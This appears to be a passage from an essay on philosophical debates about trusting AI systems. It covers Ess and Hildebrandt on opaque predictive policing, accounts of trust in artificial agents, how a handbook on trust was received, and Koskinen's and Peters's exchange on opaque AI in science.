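One of Ess's two main examples comes from the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt. Police departments gather personal data from social media and other databases, and use AI to predict who is likely to commit a crime, so that they can intervene beforehand. Suppose such a system flags a man because his contacts and movements resemble those of past burglars. If a human witness accused him in court, he could question the witness and offer another explanation of the same facts. Hildebrandt argues that due process includes this chance to contest how others "read" us. The man has no such chance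 against the software, because the police collected the data without his knowledge and even the system's creators don't fully understand how it reached its result.

Ess adds that lawyers and judges interpret evidence within relationships of trust and mistrust that machines cannot take part in. Hildebrandt's objection is stronger without this addition, because it is the opacity that wrongs the man. A secret informer whose reasons nobody could examine would wrong him in the same way, even though informers have bodies, emotions and free choice. A simple scoring rule that the police had published would at least let him dispute his score, even though nobody could trust the rule in Ess's sense. Ess accepts that we may have to rely on such systems, ideally in well-understood and tightly limited circumstances.

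Ess is equally worried about making citizens transparent. Eric Schmidt, as head of Google, suggested that if people are doing something they want to hide, perhaps they shouldn't be doing it. Ess compares this view with the outlook of authoritarian regimes, and quotes Shannon Vallor's warning that constant surveillance technologies could make trust between people unnecessary.

### Other views of artificial agents

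Weckert agrees with Ess that trust requires choice on both sides, but he thinks some devices have, or will eventually have, enough human-like autonomy to choose. They therefore disagree about machines rather than trust. Ess replies that many philosophers distinguish full human autonomy from a more limited "artificial autonomy". His reply depends on the premise that artificial autonomy does not include practical wisdom.

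Other writers pay more attention to the people behind the machine. In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Wolf (2011) write from a software developer's perspective. They complain that researchers too often look only at artificial agents and the people who meet them after deployment, and they insist that those who design, implement and deploy the agents are crucial. Their model of trust covers face-to-face and digital dealings. It borrows from object-oriented programming, in which programmers define a general type and then more specific ones that inherit its features.

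The same three wrote the handbook's chapter *Trust in Artificial Agents* (2020). Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, cites it as allowing trust in AI applications, though she thinks we can only rely on them. The chapter uses a separate label, "TRUST*", so it may not conflict with the usual accounts of trust between people.

In *Trust in engineering*, Philip Nickel says that we rely directly on artefacts and trust the engineers who "stand behind" them. Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, instead distinguishes four levels of trust in artificial agents, based on how autonomous the agent is, how much the person risks and whether the two deal with each other directly.

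### Would we lose anything by refusing to trust machines?

Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a conclusion like Ess's for different reasons. Drawing on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al argues that trust helps people overcome their vulnerability to one another, and that it can do this only if the trusted party is able to respond to trust. A colleague who sees that you are counting on her, for example, may try harder not to let you down. Animals and institutions could also respond in this way, so we might trust them, but "narrow" AI systems, built for limited tasks, cannot. Al concludes that we should trust those who can respond to our trust and whom we can hold responsible.

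Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust would be best to have. Nguyen offers one alternative to the orthodox concept. He thinks that trusting something means relying on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail, so a climber can trust a rope. Viehoff finds that either concept would serve us well if everyone used it consistently, but people might adopt Nguyen's wider concept while keeping assumptions that belong to the orthodox one. Al fears that people who call software trustworthy will think that it shares responsibility with the company that sells it, or that the company has none.

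Viehoff replies that if we can't trust machines, we can't distrust them either. A company could then tell someone who complained about its system that she had made a category mistake, because she could only rely on it or not. Viehoff thinks we need distrust, with its anger and emotional distance, towards technology that is hard to understand and that large companies more or less force people to use. Expressing distrust might also push designers to do better. Viehoff therefore has some sympathy for another of Nickel's proposals, that we can trust a system to serve its purpose but should blame the designer if it fails.

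This reply leaves out that distrust can misdirect blame just as trust can. The man whom the police software flagged would probably do better to distrust the department that uses it and the firm that sold it, because they can answer him. Under the narrow concept, he can still call the software inaccurate and demand an inspection. Viehoff admits that weighing the risks is partly an empirical matter, and cites one finding that supports the wider concept. People who think AI systems can be trustworthy are no more likely than others to attribute full moral responsibility to them.

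Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, argues against dismissing trust in autonomous agents as misplaced, but also against applying frameworks of "genuine" trust to them. *Should we Trust Social Robots* (2025) separates three questions: whether we can trust such robots, whether they can be trustworthy, and whether we should trust them. This distinction helps clarify Ess's position. His charge of deception makes sense only if people do come to trust machines that imitate emotion, so his claim that we cannot trust them is best read as meaning that such trust is never well placed.

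### Ess's premises and present systems

Present AI systems most challenge Ess's premise about judgment. He doubted that computers could reproduce practical wisdom, on the grounds that it does not work by algorithm. Language models do run on algorithms, but their developers don't write a rule for each case. The models can weigh the details of an unfamiliar situation, decide which of several conflicting norms matters most, and change their answer after a good objection. They do this unevenly, as people do. Ess could reply that practical wisdom also involves the freedom to choose one's norms, and that good answers do not demonstrate freedom. His argument would then depend on autonomy, and the claim about what computers can work out would add little to it.

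Chatbots also give some reason to doubt Al's premise about responsiveness and Masotti's comparison of AI systems with calculators. A calculator gives the same answer however much depends on it. If you tell a chatbot that you are about to give a child the dose it suggested, it may well become more cautious and advise you to ask a pharmacist. It is much harder to tell whether it is treating your reliance as a reason to be careful or only producing the kind of text that usually follows such a message. In any case, Al's conclusion was about narrow systems and may not extend to general-purpose ones.

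Greater ability in machines leaves the premises about emotion and consciousness largely unaffected. A chatbot that expresses concern more fluently may feel something or may only be a better imitation, and we cannot tell which from its fluency alone. Putting a language model into a robot would give it a body, but not the vulnerability and need for others that Løgstrup had in mind. Greater ability does not answer Hildebrandt's objection either, because the accused still cannot contest a more accurate prediction if nobody can explain to him how the system arrived at it.

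## How have philosophers received and used the book?

Three philosophers praise the handbook on its publisher's website, and later writers have cited and argued with several of its chapters. Web searches in English and German found no independent review, though one may exist, perhaps in a journal on the ethics of technology.

### Endorsements and reviews

Routledge prints three endorsements on its page for the handbook. Katherine Hawley called it "a major landmark for trust research within philosophy and beyond". She liked how it connects philosophical work on trust with justice and power, and with practical questions about institutions and new technologies. Carolyn McLeod recommended it to newcomers and to people who have known the literature for years. Martin Kusch, of the University of Vienna, wrote that work on trust is spread over many disciplines, and that advances in one can take years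 or even decades to reach the others. He thought the handbook broke down these barriers.

All three know the subject well, but publishers print endorsements to sell books and leave out anything less flattering. Hawley also had a personal interest, since D'Cruz discusses her theory at length in one chapter and doesn't always agree with it.

PERITIA's announcement of the book adds little. It takes the phrase "insightful analyses of a variety of pressing issues about trust" word for word from McLeod, then borrows from Hawley's endorsement. Simon sat on the project's advisory board, so her colleagues were sharing good news.

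The lack of reviews is a little surprising, because *The Philosophy of Trust*, which Paul Faulkner and Thomas Simpson edited in 2017, received at least three. Goldberg recommended that book to "anyone with even a passing interest in the nature of trust". Holtzen (2019) was also pleased with it but wished it had included an essay on religion or on how trust relates to the virtues. The third review appeared in *Metapsychology*. Handbooks may be harder to review, because 31 short overviews give a critic less to argue with than essays that each defend a thesis.

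Faulkner and Simpson's collection has fifteen essays, loosely grouped around cooperation, knowledge and social philosophy. In one of them, Hawley questions whether the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability applies to groups and organisations at all, which is a reason to be cautious about extending her commitment account to companies. Dormandy's *Trust in Epistemology* (2020) concentrates on trust as a source of knowledge, and its topics include whether trusting oneself is an intellectual virtue. Simon's handbook covers many of the same topics more briefly and adds law, the economy, medicine and particular technologies.

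### Citations

McLeod's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites at least six of the handbook's chapters, most of them briefly. She lists Sullins's chapter on robots among writings about trust that is not between two people, such as trust in governments, in science and in oneself. She puts "trust" in quotation marks here, and she reports that trust in institutions must resemble trust between people, a condition that applies to the whole list. She therefore notes that philosophers write about trusting robots but does not endorse the idea.

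McLeod cites Naomi Scheman's chapter for the suggestion that trust takes several forms, so no single feature distinguishes them all from reliance. She also cites Scheman and Nancy Nyquist Potter on how stereotypes lead people to distrust whole groups.

D'Cruz's chapter gets closer attention. McLeod draws on it for a list of points about distrust that philosophers mostly accept, and she repeats his example of the financier. But she defends Meena Krishnamurthy against his criticism. Krishnamurthy drew on Martin Luther King Jr.'s writings to describe distrust as the confident belief that others will not act justly, and she used this account to explain how distrust can move people to resist tyranny. D'Cruz objected that the account is too narrow, because you can distrust a salesperson at your door without predicting that he will do anything wrong. McLeod replies that Krishnamurthy built her account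 for a particular purpose, and that D'Cruz doesn't explain why it has to cover salespeople.

In June 2026 a State University of New York page listed 34 citations of D'Cruz's chapter in Scopus, a database of academic publications. That is between five and six a year, but the figure doesn't cover the other thirty chapters. A passing mention, like McLeod's of Sullins, also counts as much as her argument with D'Cruz. Scopus covers journals better than books, which matters in philosophy, and no citation count includes the students who read a chapter for a course. The total also isn't broken down by discipline, so we can't use it to check whether Kusch was right about the barriers.

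### Koskinen on science that uses AI

Koskinen's December 2023 paper on AI-based science cites handbook chapters from both sides of a dispute. She cites Miller and Freiman's chapter and Rolin's, among other works, for what she calls the "necessary trust view", which holds that scientists must trust one another to produce knowledge together, and that they can trust only agents who can take responsibility for what they do. For the opposite approach, which allows trust in AI applications, she cites Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Wolf. Koskinen complains that work taking this approach usually leaves out why scientists need trust.

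Miller and Freiman do not fully support the necessary trust view, since they have proposed that people can "quasi-trust" instruments. Koskinen acknowledges this, but she thinks it is a separate issue. In her view, a scientist may well have an attitude to her instruments that goes beyond reliance, but what matters for science is whether she is justified in relying on them.

Like Hardwig, Koskinen starts from the fact that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Scientists have to trust these colleagues' honesty, care and value judgments. Peer review and good record-keeping reduce the need for such trust but cannot remove it, because scientists then have to trust the reviewers and record-keepers.

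The orthodox view easily accounts for trust in traditional instruments by treating it as trust in their makers. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but someone else does and can be held accountable for it.

Koskinen argues that machine learning breaks this chain. She borrows a distinction from Paul Humphreys's 2009 work on computer simulations. A process is opaque to you if you don't know everything about it that bears on its results, though usually you could learn. It is *essentially* opaque to you if you could never know all this, given the kind of being you are. Koskinen holds that many AI applications are essentially opaque to everyone, including their developers. She concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the choices built into them, and that scientists who use them rely on them blindly.

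One of Koskinen's examples is a small, garish patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. Anyone can print it and place it in a scene, and a classifier will then label the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else is there. Koskinen says it is not entirely clear why this works. A scientist would probably notice if software labeled a seagull a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake with an equally obscure cause.

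One of the solutions Koskinen considers comes from Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who argue that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results, for instance by testing it and looking at its past successes. Koskinen agrees that scientists work this way, but objects that this account leaves out trust and responsibility.

Another possibility is to treat the scientist and the software as one extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. Andy Clark points out that we don't usually monitor our own memory, so he sees no need to monitor a device that has become part of our thinking. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life. Historians don't accept people's recollections without question, and scientists have to justify their claims publicly, in a way that doesn't depend on what went on in their heads. When a claim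 comes from an opaque AI application, scientists may be able to offer only a rough reconstruction of how the application reached it.

Her argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. She agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when an AI application only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means. The same should apply to a mathematical proof that people can check line by line, however the software found it. The difficult cases are those in which the output is itself the evidence, as when software sorts more images than any team could look at.

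### Replies to Koskinen

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, points out that many machine-learning models are transparent, and that simple ones often perform as well as complex ones. His main objection, though, is that people can take responsibility for something without fully understanding it. The parents of a three-year-old often cannot tell why he did something, yet they are liable if he damages someone's property. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, not even the researcher could answer for their conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough if developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. He also worries that Koskinen's condition would let companies disclaim responsibility for any product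 that nobody understands.

The example of the child is not very convincing, and the comparison with researchers is much stronger. Parents who pay for a window their son broke are compensating for the damage, which doesn't commit them to vouching for what he says. But a scientist who uses a classifier needs someone to vouch for its output.

Koskinen responds, as Peters quotes her in his next paper, that researchers can publicly provide everything their colleagues need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, even though their minds are opaque. In her view, the available methods for explaining AI outputs cannot do this. She also denies that she is excusing the companies, since developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for building a tool even if they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility for it (roughly, vouch for its results).

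In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters says that a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can give colleagues what they need to trust her diagnosis by pointing to the plaques on the scan, describing her training and citing her record of accurate diagnoses. He argues that AI systems can in principle come with the same three things. Some programs highlight the features that most influenced a classification, and developers can check these explanations by masking the highlighted features and seeing whether the system does worse. They can also look for signs that race or gender had an undue influence. Peters admits that no such method is foolproof, but he says the same of scientists' accounts of their own reasoning. He suggests that trust comes in degrees, and that research using opaque AI might deserve somewhat less of it than research by humans alone.

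The comparison works well for training and past accuracy, but less well for the scan. When the neuroradiologist points to the plaques, a colleague can look at them and decide whether they support the diagnosis. A highlighted patch on an image may show where the software found something but not what it found. Peters's reply is therefore more persuasive for systems whose features human experts can interpret.

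(Peters accepts that science needs trust between agents, but his second paper cites none of the handbook's chapters. A citation count would miss anything they contributed to this exchange through Koskinen.)

*Of opaque oracles*, a paper in the journal *Synthese*, argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone to understand it, provided that researchers have convincingly shown it to be reliable for the purpose at hand. Others must be able to trust those researchers to have done the tests properly. The paper uses the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

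This keeps more of the view that trust is necessary than it may seem to. Scientists still have to trust other people, but now they trust those who tested the system rather than those who understand how it works. Simon made a similar point in 2010 about checking the records of human experts.

The proposal suits AlphaFold2 because researchers can determine a protein's structure in the laboratory and compare it with the prediction. It helps less with Koskinen's worry about value judgments. Suppose sociologists use software to label millions of online posts as hateful or merely rude. Testers can measure how often the software's labels match those of human readers on a sample. But someone still has to defend the readers' standard, and a high match rate on the sample doesn't guarantee that the software's other labels meet that standard.
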